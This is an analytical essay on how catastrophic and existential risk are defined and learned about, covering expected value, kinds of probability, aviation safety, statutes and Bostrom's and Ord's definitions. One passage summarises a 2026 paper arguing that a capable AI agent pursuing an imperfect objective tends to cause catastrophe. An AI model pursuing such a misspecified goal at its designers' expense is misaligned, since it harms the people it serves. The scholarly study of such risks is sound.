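# Catastrophic Risk: Low Probability, Irreversible Loss and the Limits of Experiment

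## Risk, irreversible loss and three ways of learning

A catastrophic risk is a probability above zero of a catastrophic outcome, such as a nuclear war, the impact of a large asteroid or a pandemic that kills much of humanity. Philosophers, economists and engineers who write about such risks often return to two questions. The first is what makes an outcome catastrophic, including whether it must be improbable or irreversible. Competing definitions emphasize either the size of the loss or its permanence. The second is how to learn about an event that must not happen even once.

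The questions are linked because rarity and irreversibility, which some writers include in their definitions, also make learning harder. Rare events leave little data. Engineers can use a city's records to estimate the next flood if it floods every ten years, but they probably have no records if it floods every ten thousand. Irreversible events rule out a second try, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and still have something to apply the lesson to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that trial and error cannot work for the worst of these risks, but others dispute this.

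### Risk and expected value

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a bad event, its cause or its probability. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson defines a risk as a probability above zero paired with an outcome that the decision-maker considers worse than the status quo. People may know both, only one, or neither. Someone who plays Russian roulette with one loaded chamber out of six knows the probability (1/6) and the outcome (death). A smoker knows that lung cancer is a possible outcome but not their exact probability of getting it. With a radically new technology, people may know neither the probability nor the outcome.

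The usual way to compare risks is by expected value, the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, uses a fire extinguisher to explain why the most likely outcome can be a poor guide to action. Suppose, using invented figures, that a £300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed by fire in the next ten years, and that a £40 extinguisher would halve that chance. The extinguisher would cut the expected loss from £300 to £150, or £190 including its price, so it is worth buying even though the owner will almost certainly never use it.

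The same arithmetic can also make a catastrophe count for less. Broome compares the tens of millions of deaths he expected from the likely course of climate change with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collapse that kills billions. Billions divided by a hundred is tens of millions, so if deaths are all that count, the unlikely collapse does not dominate the likely harm.

In many technical fields "risk" now means probability multiplied by severity, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces to the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 report. One certain death a year and a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a thousand deaths both come to one expected death a year, but the first hazard produces data every year and the second may produce none for centuries. Multiplying hides this difference, whereas Stefánsson's pair keeps probability and severity separate.

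### Two kinds of probability

A figure like "1 in 1,000" can be a claim about the evidence or about the world. Evidential probability is how likely a claim is given a particular body of evidence, so it varies between people who have different evidence. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) notes that it can usually be thought of as roughly the confidence that would be rational for someone with exactly that evidence. Objective chance is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives an example of each. The evidential example is that, in light of the seismological and geological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade. The example of objective chance is that a particular radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years, which would be true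 even if nobody knew about radium.

Chance and reasonable belief can differ even for a coin toss. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis imagines a coin that everyone is sure is fair, to be tossed at noon. In the morning the chance of heads is 50%, and a reasonable person believes in heads to degree 50%. In the afternoon a fairly reliable witness reports that the coin fell heads. That person's degree of belief should now be close to 100%, although the chance just before noon was still 50%.

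Lewis also has a case in which nobody is sure of the chance. A person believes to degree 27% that the coin's chance of heads is 50%, to degree 22% that it is 35%, and to degree 51% that it is 80%. Their confidence in heads should then be

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62

The 62% probability of heads describes the state of the person's evidence, since the coin doesn't have a 62% chance of heads under any of the three hypotheses. Most published probabilities of catastrophe probably also describe the state of someone's evidence.

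To extend Lewis's example, suppose the three hypotheses are about the coin's chance of heads on every toss, and the first toss comes up heads. The 80% hypothesis predicted heads most strongly, so its weight rises from 51% to about 66%, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises to about 68%. The result has changed the evidential probability but not the coin's chance of heads. Changing that chance would require a different coin or, for a real hazard, a safety measure. A few hundred more tosses would almost settle which hypothesis is true, but we cannot learn this way if the first tails permanently ends the series.

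Whether an event like a war has an objective chance is disputed. On one view, the only chances are those in fundamental physics, and if fundamental physics is deterministic, every past and future event has a chance of 0 or 1. Greaves thinks this view is mistaken. Any useful description of coins gives a fair coin a one-half chance of landing heads, and she suggests that a good theory of political systems might similarly include a chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. Someone who rejects such chances can still read Kennedy's figure as an evidential probability.

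### How much anyone knows about the probability

Often the evidence does not support a single probability estimate. Stefánsson sorts catastrophic risks by how severe the uncertainty is. In the mildest cases, the probabilities are known. His example is an asteroid collision, whose probability astronomers can calculate with good confidence. In the next category, people can only compare probabilities. He cites the economists Wagner and Weitzman, who claimed that global warming has at least a 10% chance of catastrophic consequences. If they are right, a climate catastrophe is at least as probable as drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of ten, but their claim does not establish how much more probable it is, if at all.

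Bare awareness of a possibility comes further along. Stefánsson puts human extinction through artificial intelligence here, arguing that experts who offer a probability would readily accept that it is a guess. The last case is unawareness. A person may suspect that some outcome they have not thought of could be disastrous, and how to respond rationally to that suspicion is an open question. Or they may neither think of the outcome nor suspect that they are missing one, in which case they have nothing to deliberate about.

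The level of knowledge matters because the rule for choosing may depend on it. Suppose a catastrophe has a value of −100, and a measure that is certain to prevent it has a value of −12. If the probability of the catastrophe is known to be 10%, doing nothing has an expected value of −10 and is better than the measure. If the probability is known only to lie between 10% and 20%, the expected value of doing nothing lies between −10 and −20. One cautious rule that Stefánsson discusses, maxmin expected utility, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, so it favours the measure, at −12 against −20. With no probabilities at all, the corresponding rule compares worst outcomes, −12 against −100, and would favour the measure even if its value were −99. These rules therefore become more cautious as knowledge decreases, and can end up accepting a loss almost as large as the catastrophe.

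The levels are less sharply separated than their names suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that only idealised dice and coins have probabilities known with certainty, so treating any other probability as known is a simplification. This is reasonable for a mechanical part with a long and well-documented record of use. For a new type of part, experts can only estimate how often it will fail, and they need to keep revising the estimate. A hazard moves towards the mild end of Stefánsson's scale largely as people gain experience with it.

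### Experiment, observation and modelling

An experiment is a deliberate intervention that someone makes at least partly to learn from its result. Observation is the recording of events that nobody arranged for that purpose. Modelling uses theory, or data about other cases, to work out what would happen in a case that nobody has seen. Whether an event is an experiment depends on its purpose. A test pilot who stalls an aircraft to see how it recovers is experimenting, while an airline that flies passengers to Lisbon is not, even though both flights yield data.

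The three ways of learning normally work together in the case of aircraft failure. The target comes from modelling. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the general objective for an aircraft's systems is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. Engineers then have to show by calculation and testing that a design meets this target.

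Calculation can go wrong in ways that are hard to spot from inside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves, each of which fails with probability 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 1 in a billion. But valves in the same factory hall can all burn in the same fire. If such a fire has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the true probability of all three failing is about ten thousand times the calculated one, even though the multiplication is correct.

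Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, restates an argument that he and Bev Littlewood, both specialists in software reliability, made in 1993: the flying that a new aircraft does before certification adds almost nothing to the case for a rate of one accident per billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. A design that meets the target would almost certainly complete 3,000 hours of test flights without an accident, but a design a thousand times worse, with one accident per million hours, would have a 99.7% chance of doing the same. A clean record therefore hardly favours one over the other, and it leaves the engineers about as confident as they were before the tests.

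Jetliners nonetheless seem to have reached such rates. The sociologist John Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, attributes this to observation. In his account, engineers calculated and measured everything they realistically could, then spent decades investigating failures and close calls for whatever the tests and models had missed. For each further nine of reliability (from 99.99% to 99.999%, say), engineers must allow for circumstances ten times rarer, and eventually these include something nobody thought to test. This interpretation of the industry's history would be hard to prove, since theory and regulation improved over the same decades. Downer himself considers rigorous analysis and oversight vital. Still, given the testing arithmetic, it is hard to see where else the last few nines could have come from.

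The incident in his title is a case of learning from a failure that did little harm. In January 2024 a panel known as a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland. The seats beside the hole were empty and nobody died. Preliminary reports pointed to missing bolts, and inspectors reportedly later found badly bolted plugs on other aircraft before those failed.

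That was possible because the failure left people and wreckage to study, and because other aircraft were similar enough for the lesson to apply to them. Downer stresses the similarity, noting that manufacturers kept to a stable design and held off on attractive new materials and layouts, partly so that old experience would still apply. People learn less when either condition weakens. Searle, writing in *The Safety Paradox* as director of safety at the airline association IATA, observes that accident reports drove much of the early improvement in flying, but that accidents are now very rare, so investigators have fewer to learn from. Incidents that stopped short of disaster partly make up for this, and an LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* describes how investigators draw lessons from them. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that the practices that make jetliners safe transfer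 much less well to other technologies than people tend to believe.

"Survivable" here must mean survivable by whoever does the learning. A paper in the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) recounts that the de Havilland Comet, an early jetliner, suffered several catastrophic accidents before it was grounded. The accidents killed people, but the aircraft industry survived them and went on to build other jets.

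### Large, improbable, irreversible

A crash of that kind is irreversible for the victims, small compared with a world war and, today, improbable on any given flight. A loss can be irreversible, large or improbable without being the other two, though people often conflate these properties when they talk about catastrophe.

A loss can be large, improbable or irreversible without being either of the other two. Hurricanes do billions of dollars of damage to buildings in the United States in most years, and owners can usually rebuild, though the deaths in the same storms are irreversible. Someone who bets £1 that a fair coin will not land heads twenty times in a row has about a one in a million chance of losing, and could earn the pound back in minutes. Deleting the only copy of a dull holiday photograph is an irreversible loss, but a trivial and common one.

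The probability of a disaster also depends on the period considered, while its size and irreversibility do not. A disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, independent from year to year, has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a thousand years. The probability can also change while the event stays the same. A nuclear war that would have been fatal to civilisation in a calm year would have been just as large and irreversible in the week when Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

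## Definitions by size of loss and low probability

A fire on a funicular train at Kaprun, Austria, killed 155 people in November 2000. The country mourned for two days, and the regional governor called the fire a catastrophe. Stefánsson, who misdates the fire to 2010, compares it with the 552 deaths on Austria's roads that year. Few people would call the road deaths a catastrophe, although there were more than three times as many. Some writers define catastrophe by the size of the loss and accept that everyday usage is inconsistent. Others look for what distinguishes the train fire from the road deaths, and several of them include low probability in their definitions.

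### A line below which outcomes are catastrophic

Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, defines a catastrophe by the size of the loss. As Stefánsson presents the definition, an outcome o is catastrophic for a person or a society when u(o) ≤ n, where the utility function u measures how desirable that person or society finds each outcome and n is a threshold. The definition does not depend on probability or reversibility. Some economists use a similar definition, in which a catastrophe is an event that pushes consumption below a set level.

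If the threshold n is set suitably, the Kaprun fire is a catastrophe for Austria. Whether 155 road deaths are also a catastrophe depends on how we count outcomes. If the government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die over the next four months, it seems natural to treat the deaths as a single outcome below the threshold, because one decision produced them all. If no single decision lies behind them, they look more like a hundred separate outcomes, none of them near the threshold. The definition does not specify which count is right.

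A threshold also makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility. Suppose the threshold n is −100. A 10% chance of an outcome worth −99 lowers an option's expected utility by 9.9, and a 10% chance of one worth −101 lowers it by 10.1. Only the second outcome is a catastrophe, but the difference of 0.2 is just 10% of the two-unit gap between the outcomes, with no extra penalty for crossing the threshold. Anyone who thinks catastrophes deserve special aversion has to depart from expected utility.

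Peterson listed conditions that a catastrophe-averse rule ought to meet and showed that no rule can meet them all. According to Stefánsson, the proof shows that such aversion violates principles strictly weaker than those of expected utility theory, so rejecting expected utility theory is not enough to avoid the result. Peterson concluded that decision-makers should give up rigid rules such as maximin, which compares only worst outcomes, and went on to consider a less rigid kind of aversion.

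A theorem that Peterson published in 2006, about the precautionary principle, gives a feel for how such clashes arise. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, restates and generalises it. The theorem concerns two conditions:

- Precaution: the agent prefers whichever option is less likely to end fatally, and is indifferent between options that are equally likely to.
- Covariance: other things being equal, an option improves if a worse outcome becomes less likely and a better one more likely.

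No agent can satisfy both covariance and precaution, as a choice between two options shows. Each option carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first also offers a 66% chance of winning £10 and a 33% chance of winning £100, and the second swaps the prizes, so that £100 has the 66% chance. Covariance makes the second option strictly better, but precaution requires the agent to be indifferent because the chance of catastrophe is the same.

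Stewart allows that a defender of precaution might try to avoid the problem by dropping the indifference clause and letting ordinary gains break ties, but Peterson has a second impossibility theorem that does not need that clause. It instead assumes, roughly, that the agent will trade some small change in the chance of a fatal outcome against ordinary gains.

I think most of the real disagreement is about that assumption, which expected utility theory shares. Stefánsson illustrates the assumption with a project that would raise global GDP by 0.1% but carries some chance of human extinction. An expected utility maximiser who values the extra GDP must accept the project if the chance of extinction is small enough. Many people find this hard to accept, yet they will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill despite a tiny risk of being killed by a car.

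The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that the assumptions behind Peterson's theorems exclude many cases in which people cannot say which of two outcomes is worse, or how likely either is. He thinks the precautionary principle matters most in such cases. Stewart's version of the first theorem holds without the assumption that all options are comparable, so one cannot defend the principle as Peterson formulated it by appealing to incomparable values. Stewart also points out that drawing any line between catastrophic and other outcomes assumes a good deal about how precisely we can measure value.

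Few of these writers say where the line should go. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give bounds for one setting, in which an AI agent pursues an imperfect description of what its designer wants. They use two baselines, both scored by the designer's true preferences:

- V₀ is the best expected score of an agent whose behaviour carries no information about its environment or about those preferences. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
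- V̄ is the best expected score of an agent that knows its environment and skilfully pursues a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† somewhere in the range

V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀

where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the score under the unrelated goal. If V̄ is 0, σ̄ is 0.1 and V₀ is 0.5, the threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.5. For software that runs an electricity grid, V₀ corresponds to the value of the grid under its present human managers.

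Like Peterson's definition, this one uses a threshold, but it ties the threshold to something other than the agent's feelings about outcomes. It does not require catastrophe to be improbable, and could hardly do so, because Marklund and colleagues argue that under their conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal of this sort tends to produce catastrophe. The range for V† is wide, and a designer who set it at the upper end would have to call even the slightest shortfall from V₀ catastrophic.

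### Equal expected deaths, unequal catastrophes

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proposed a definition in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that compares risks and sets no threshold. Write (p, k) for a probability p of k deaths. Risk (p, k) is more catastrophic than risk (p′, k′) when

pk = p′k′ and k > k′

A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected number of deaths as one certain death, since 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 × 1 = 1. The first risk is more catastrophic because it could kill more people.

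Under this definition, the more catastrophic of two risks is also the less probable, because if their expected deaths are equal, the one with more deaths must have a lower probability. Keeney held expected deaths fixed to isolate people's attitude to deaths that occur together, since a preference between two risks might otherwise simply reflect the difference in expected deaths. As a result, the definition cannot rank a certain loss of a million lives against a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss. The first is plainly worse, but the expected deaths differ, so neither counts as more catastrophic.

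Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, extend the idea to risks with many possible death tolls, calling a risk more catastrophic when those tolls are more spread out around the same average. Their example is the American practice of keeping the President and Vice President on separate planes. Suppose that each flight has a 1% chance of a fatal crash. If the two travel together, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they travel apart, the chance that both die falls to 0.01%, but the chance that exactly one dies is 1.98%. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way, but travelling together is more catastrophic.

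Whether flying together is worse than flying separately depends on who is flying. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective, without knowing which. He thought they should fly together, because each person's chance of survival is the same either way and, if their plane crashed, almost nobody would be left to grieve.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for special concern about very large losses. Rheinberger and Treich quote his comparison of three environmental problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Expected deaths are 200 in each case, but Sunstein thinks the government should deal with the first problem first, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm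 society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. This seems right to me, since a country might not survive 200 million deaths. But the argument depends on the size of the loss, not on its low probability. If each further death does more damage than the last, the first problem has the greatest expected damage, and an expected utility maximiser will put it first without a special rule for rare events.

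Surveys give little sign that people share this concern. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results on choices between risks to other people's lives. People leaned towards the more catastrophic option in 13 of them and away from it in three, and the other three were mixed. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports one of the three results in which people leaned away. A majority preferred the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of N to an independent 1/N risk for everyone.

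The surveys are weak evidence about real catastrophes. All the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than a thousand deaths. The wording also strongly affected the answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected deaths. When the results were described as deaths, 78% of people chose the gamble, compared with 28% when the same results were described as lives saved.

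Aversion to Keeney's kind of catastrophe can also conflict with fairness. Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors, Ann and Bob, that would struggle to replace them. Under one policy Ann certainly dies, and under the other each doctor has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies. The second shares the risk equally, but it has a 25% chance of leaving the village with no doctor. Keeney showed that the conflict is general, because anyone whose utility depends on the number of deaths, and who prefers to spread risk equitably, must favour gambles over certain losses of the same expected size.

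### Sudden and improbable harms

The jurist Richard Posner made low probability an explicit condition for a catastrophe. His 2004 book, as quoted in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), defines a catastrophe as an event that people believe "to have a very low probability of materializing" and whose harm would be so great and sudden that it would seem discontinuous with what came before. Stefánsson quotes only the part about discontinuity. Posner later widened the probability condition to also include events of unknown probability.

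The discontinuity condition gives the expected answer in the Austrian case. The Kaprun fire interrupted the normal course of events, whereas road deaths are part of it. But the word "sudden" excludes a disaster that builds up over a century, however many people it kills. The probability condition is odder, because it depends on what people believe. Suppose geologists discover that a huge eruption everyone thought very unlikely will probably happen within ten years. On Posner's original wording, the eruption would no longer count as a catastrophe, even though people would have more reason to fear it.

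In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000), the economist Graciela Chichilnisky defines a catastrophic risk as a low-probability event that can lead to major and typically irreversible losses. She uses the same definition in her encyclopedia entry *Catastrophical risk* (2002). Low probability matters more in her work than in Posner's because she argues that expected utility handles improbable events badly and proposes a rule to replace it.

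Chichilnisky's argument starts from a theorem. Suppose option x has a higher expected utility than option y by δ, and all utilities lie between −K and K. If the outcomes of both options change, however drastically, only in states of the world whose combined probability is below ε = δ/(6K), each expected utility moves by less than 2Kε = δ/3, so x stays ahead. For instance, if K is 100 and δ is 6, then ε is 1%, and changing the outcomes in states with a combined probability below 1% cannot reverse the ranking. Chichilnisky calls this insensitivity to small-probability events and concludes that expected utility undervalues catastrophic risks.

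The conclusion seems to me stronger than the theorem supports. The cut-off ε is different for each pair of options and shrinks as the gap between them shrinks, so there is no fixed probability below which expected utility ignores a loss. In Broome's fire extinguisher example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire was enough to determine the choice. Chichilnisky also cites a calculation that losing all US irrigation water and farm produce would cut the country's GDP by at most 2.5%. That figure is absurd as a measure of the harm because GDP is a poor way to measure it, and it would still be absurd if the loss were certain.

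Chichilnisky replaces the standard axioms with three of her own. The ranking of options must respond continuously (and linearly) to their utilities, it must be sensitive to low-probability events, and it must be sensitive to high-probability events. She proves that any rule satisfying all three has the form

W(x) = λ · EU(x) + (1 − λ) · Φ(x), with 0 < λ < 1

EU(x) is the ordinary expected utility of option x. Φ(x) depends only on what happens in the far tail, where states become rarer without limit. She interprets Φ(x) as a desire to avoid catastrophe.

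An invented example shows the effect of the second term. States 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, Φ is the utility that an option approaches as the states get rarer, and λ is 0.9. A cautious plan has utility 10 in every state, so it scores 10. A risky plan has utility 12 in the first 20 states and −100 in all later ones, so the chance of disaster is about one in a million. Its expected utility is almost 12, but its score is only about 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−100) = 0.8. The cautious plan therefore scores higher, as Chichilnisky intends.

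Two variations give less welcome results. If the disaster begins only after state 40, its probability drops to about one in a trillion, but the risky plan still scores about 0.8 because the second term does not depend on the tail's probability. If the disaster happens in state 20 alone and the plan has utility 12 everywhere else, the probability of disaster is again about one in a million, but Φ is now 12 and the risky plan wins easily. The rule therefore imposes a heavy penalty for an endless series of ever-rarer disasters but no extra penalty for a single rare one.

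Chichilnisky's practical example is an electricity company that maximises expected output while minimising the probability of a blackout. She says this criterion satisfies her axioms. I find it hard to see how, at least if the company subtracts a penalty multiplied by the probability of a blackout. Subtracting this amount is the same as counting the penalty as part of the loss whenever a blackout happens and then taking the expected value, so the company would still be maximising expected utility.

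### Definitions in law

Recent statutes define catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the loss. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events consequential enough to significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. It defines existential risk separately, as the potential for human extinction. The Act also refers to threats of "varying likelihood", so a threat does not have to be improbable to qualify. The loss does not have to be irreversible either, though extinction is.

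California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models, has a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the state legislature in June 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments have since brought the Act close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

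Neither state requires the loss to be irreversible or improbable. The phrase "foreseeable and material" may even exclude some improbable risks, since a harm that is remote enough may be neither. The threshold of 50 is about a third of the death toll at Kaprun. By contrast, *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), which proposes new guidance for US federal agencies, reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people.

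### Does low probability belong in the definition?

The best reason for including low probability in the definition is that people and agencies tend to neglect improbable disasters, and a name for the neglected group might help to correct this. Phillips-Robins cites psychologists who find that people ignore small probabilities and events they have never experienced. Some of the climate models behind the US government's estimates of the cost of carbon emissions leave out extreme warming. Sunstein likewise worries that governments would in practice put the first of his three problems last.

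But some causes of neglect have little to do with probability. Phillips-Robins also mentions that whoever pays to prevent a pandemic gets only part of the benefit, and that voters do not reward politicians for spending money now to avoid a disaster in fifty years. Both problems would remain if the disaster were certain. A definition restricted to improbable events would therefore exclude some neglected risks and include some risks, such as asteroid impacts, that scientists already track carefully.

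A more basic objection is that a catastrophe doesn't have to be unlikely. It would be strange to exclude climate change because Wagner and Weitzman put the risk at 10% or more. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. Chichilnisky's own leading examples of low-probability events, climate change and rising sea levels, are already happening.

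It is also unclear what "low" means. In his paper on low-probability catastrophes, Weitzman roughly estimates a 5% chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C, while Sunstein's example uses one in a million. The same risk can also count as low over a year but not over a century. Ord's one in six for the century, if spread evenly, would be about 1 in 550 each year, which many people would call low.

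For many of these risks, nobody has a precise probability. Stefánsson objects that Keeney's definition needs exact figures and so cannot classify the risks from artificial intelligence or geo-engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), which people usually call catastrophic. Phillips-Robins argues that a probability is always available, though it may be a poor one, because any choice a policymaker makes, including doing nothing, amounts to a bet on how likely the disaster is. Keeney's definition could then apply in principle, but two agencies with different guesses could disagree about which of two risks is more catastrophic even if they agreed on everything the disasters would do.

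Including low probability in the definition of "catastrophe" would make more sense if improbable risks called for a different method of decision, but under expected utility theory they don't. If a catastrophe has a value of −100, cutting its probability from 1% to zero is worth one unit, the same as cutting it from 51% to 50%. Stefánsson thinks one might reasonably doubt this, since the first cut removes the danger completely. Even so, someone who values that removal can say so separately, without making improbability part of the definition.

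### Ignoring very small risks

Regulators often treat small risks as *de minimis*, meaning too small to bother with, and either ignore them or apply laxer rules. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has in some circumstances allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. The philosopher Martin Smith notes that people commonly ignore small risks in everyday decisions, such as the risk of a fatal car accident, but that the formal practice is controversial. The main argument for it is that deliberation takes time and money, and nobody can analyse every remote possibility.

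Lundgren and Stefánsson object that ignored risks add up. Suppose a regulator ignores any chemical's risk of causing a disaster if it is below one in a million, and approves a thousand chemicals that each have a 0.9-in-a-million risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 1 in 1,100, roughly nine hundred times the cut-off, and the regulator has accepted that chance without considering it.

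An agency with perfect foresight could apply the cut-off to the whole set of chemicals, but a real one approves chemicals one at a time, forgets some past decisions and does not know what it will have to approve next year. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that agents with these limits will, over time, take greater risks than they would want on reflection. No cut-off is safe, however low, if there is no limit to how bad a catastrophe can be, as Weitzman assumes in his work on climate change. Broome doubts this assumption because humans are a finite species on a finite planet.

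Without a probability cut-off, a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a programme that will almost certainly save thousands of lives. Phillips-Robins discusses this problem as fanaticism. Putting a finite value on the loss helps somewhat. With Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction, a one-in-a-billion chance has an expected cost of $600,000 and a one-in-a-trillion chance only $600. But much higher estimates exist, and anyone can invent a scenario with a larger loss. Phillips-Robins would have agencies lower their confidence as the claimed stakes rise, because a claim that one policy will save billions of lives is more likely to result from a mistake in the analysis. He would still bar them from dismissing a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off, and would require a plausible case in words for any policy that depends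 on very small chances of very large losses.

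## Definitions by permanent loss of humanity's future

A definition based on a minimum number of deaths puts a war that kills 99% of humanity in the same class as one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, although in a world of eight billion people the second would kill only 80 million more. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the second war would end all the human history that could happen in that time.

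Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes this comparison and estimates how many future lives would be lost. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length could still be lived. Definitions of existential catastrophe are meant to describe the loss of such a future, and they have been revised several times in response to awkward cases.

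### Global and existential catastrophe

"Global catastrophe" is the looser of the two terms. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that global catastrophic risks have no single precise definition but generally involve serious damage to human well-being. Among the thresholds it lists, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people.

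An existential catastrophe differs from other catastrophes in what happens afterwards. Bostrom (2002) sorted risks in *Existential Risks* by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or cope with it. A terminal one kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have little chance of the life they aspire to. For a single person, death and lifelong imprisonment would both be terminal.

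Bostrom defines existential risks as those that are both global in scope and terminal in intensity. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He stresses that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. He treats probability as a third dimension, so a risk can be existential whether or not it is likely.

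### From extinction to lost potential

The simplest definition equates the catastrophe with extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) starts from an event that ends the existence of our descendants, a definition that is natural and easy to understand. Greaves finds that it needs refining. Humanity will eventually die out, if only in the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe. Our descendants might also evolve into a different species, or leave an uninhabitable Earth and prosper elsewhere, and neither need be a loss. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

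No change of this kind to the definition helps with a catastrophe that leaves people alive. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and prevents rebellion through mass surveillance. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Most of the damage came when the regime took power, because from then on something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually, but a definition that counts only extinction would treat the eruption as the catastrophe.

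Under Bostrom's definitions, a takeover that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential is a catastrophe as soon as it happens. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he changed the first part to "premature extinction" and specified that the potential is for "desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes extinction at the heat death of the universe if humanity has achieved a reasonably large part of its potential by then, an outcome he calls an existential success.

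The later paper also divides existential risks into four classes. They depend on "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level that is feasible:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
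- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. For example, machines without consciousness replace all conscious beings.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

It is easy to show that extinction is permanent, but much harder to show that stagnation would be. Bostrom expects survivors of a collapse to rebuild eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors would not rebuild. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would require an even more unusual cause, one that destroys every new civilisation but never kills everyone.

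In *The Precipice*, Ord shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction needs no separate mention because it destroys that potential too. A forum post, *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, quotes his explanation that the word "humanity" is not meant to exclude the value of the environment or other animals.

### A small chance of escape

Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that it is unclear whether Bostrom's definition covers the totalitarian takeover if humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent the others. But if we call it one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. They say the difficulty arises because potential is not all or nothing, so they define an existential catastrophe as an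 event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

They give no figures, but some invented ones show how the definition works. Suppose that before the takeover the future is worth 90 in expectation, that escape would restore all of this, and that a future without escape is worth nothing. If the chance of escape is 5%, the expected value after the takeover is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, so the takeover has destroyed 95% of it. Whether other chances of escape make the takeover an existential catastrophe depends on how large a fraction has to go:

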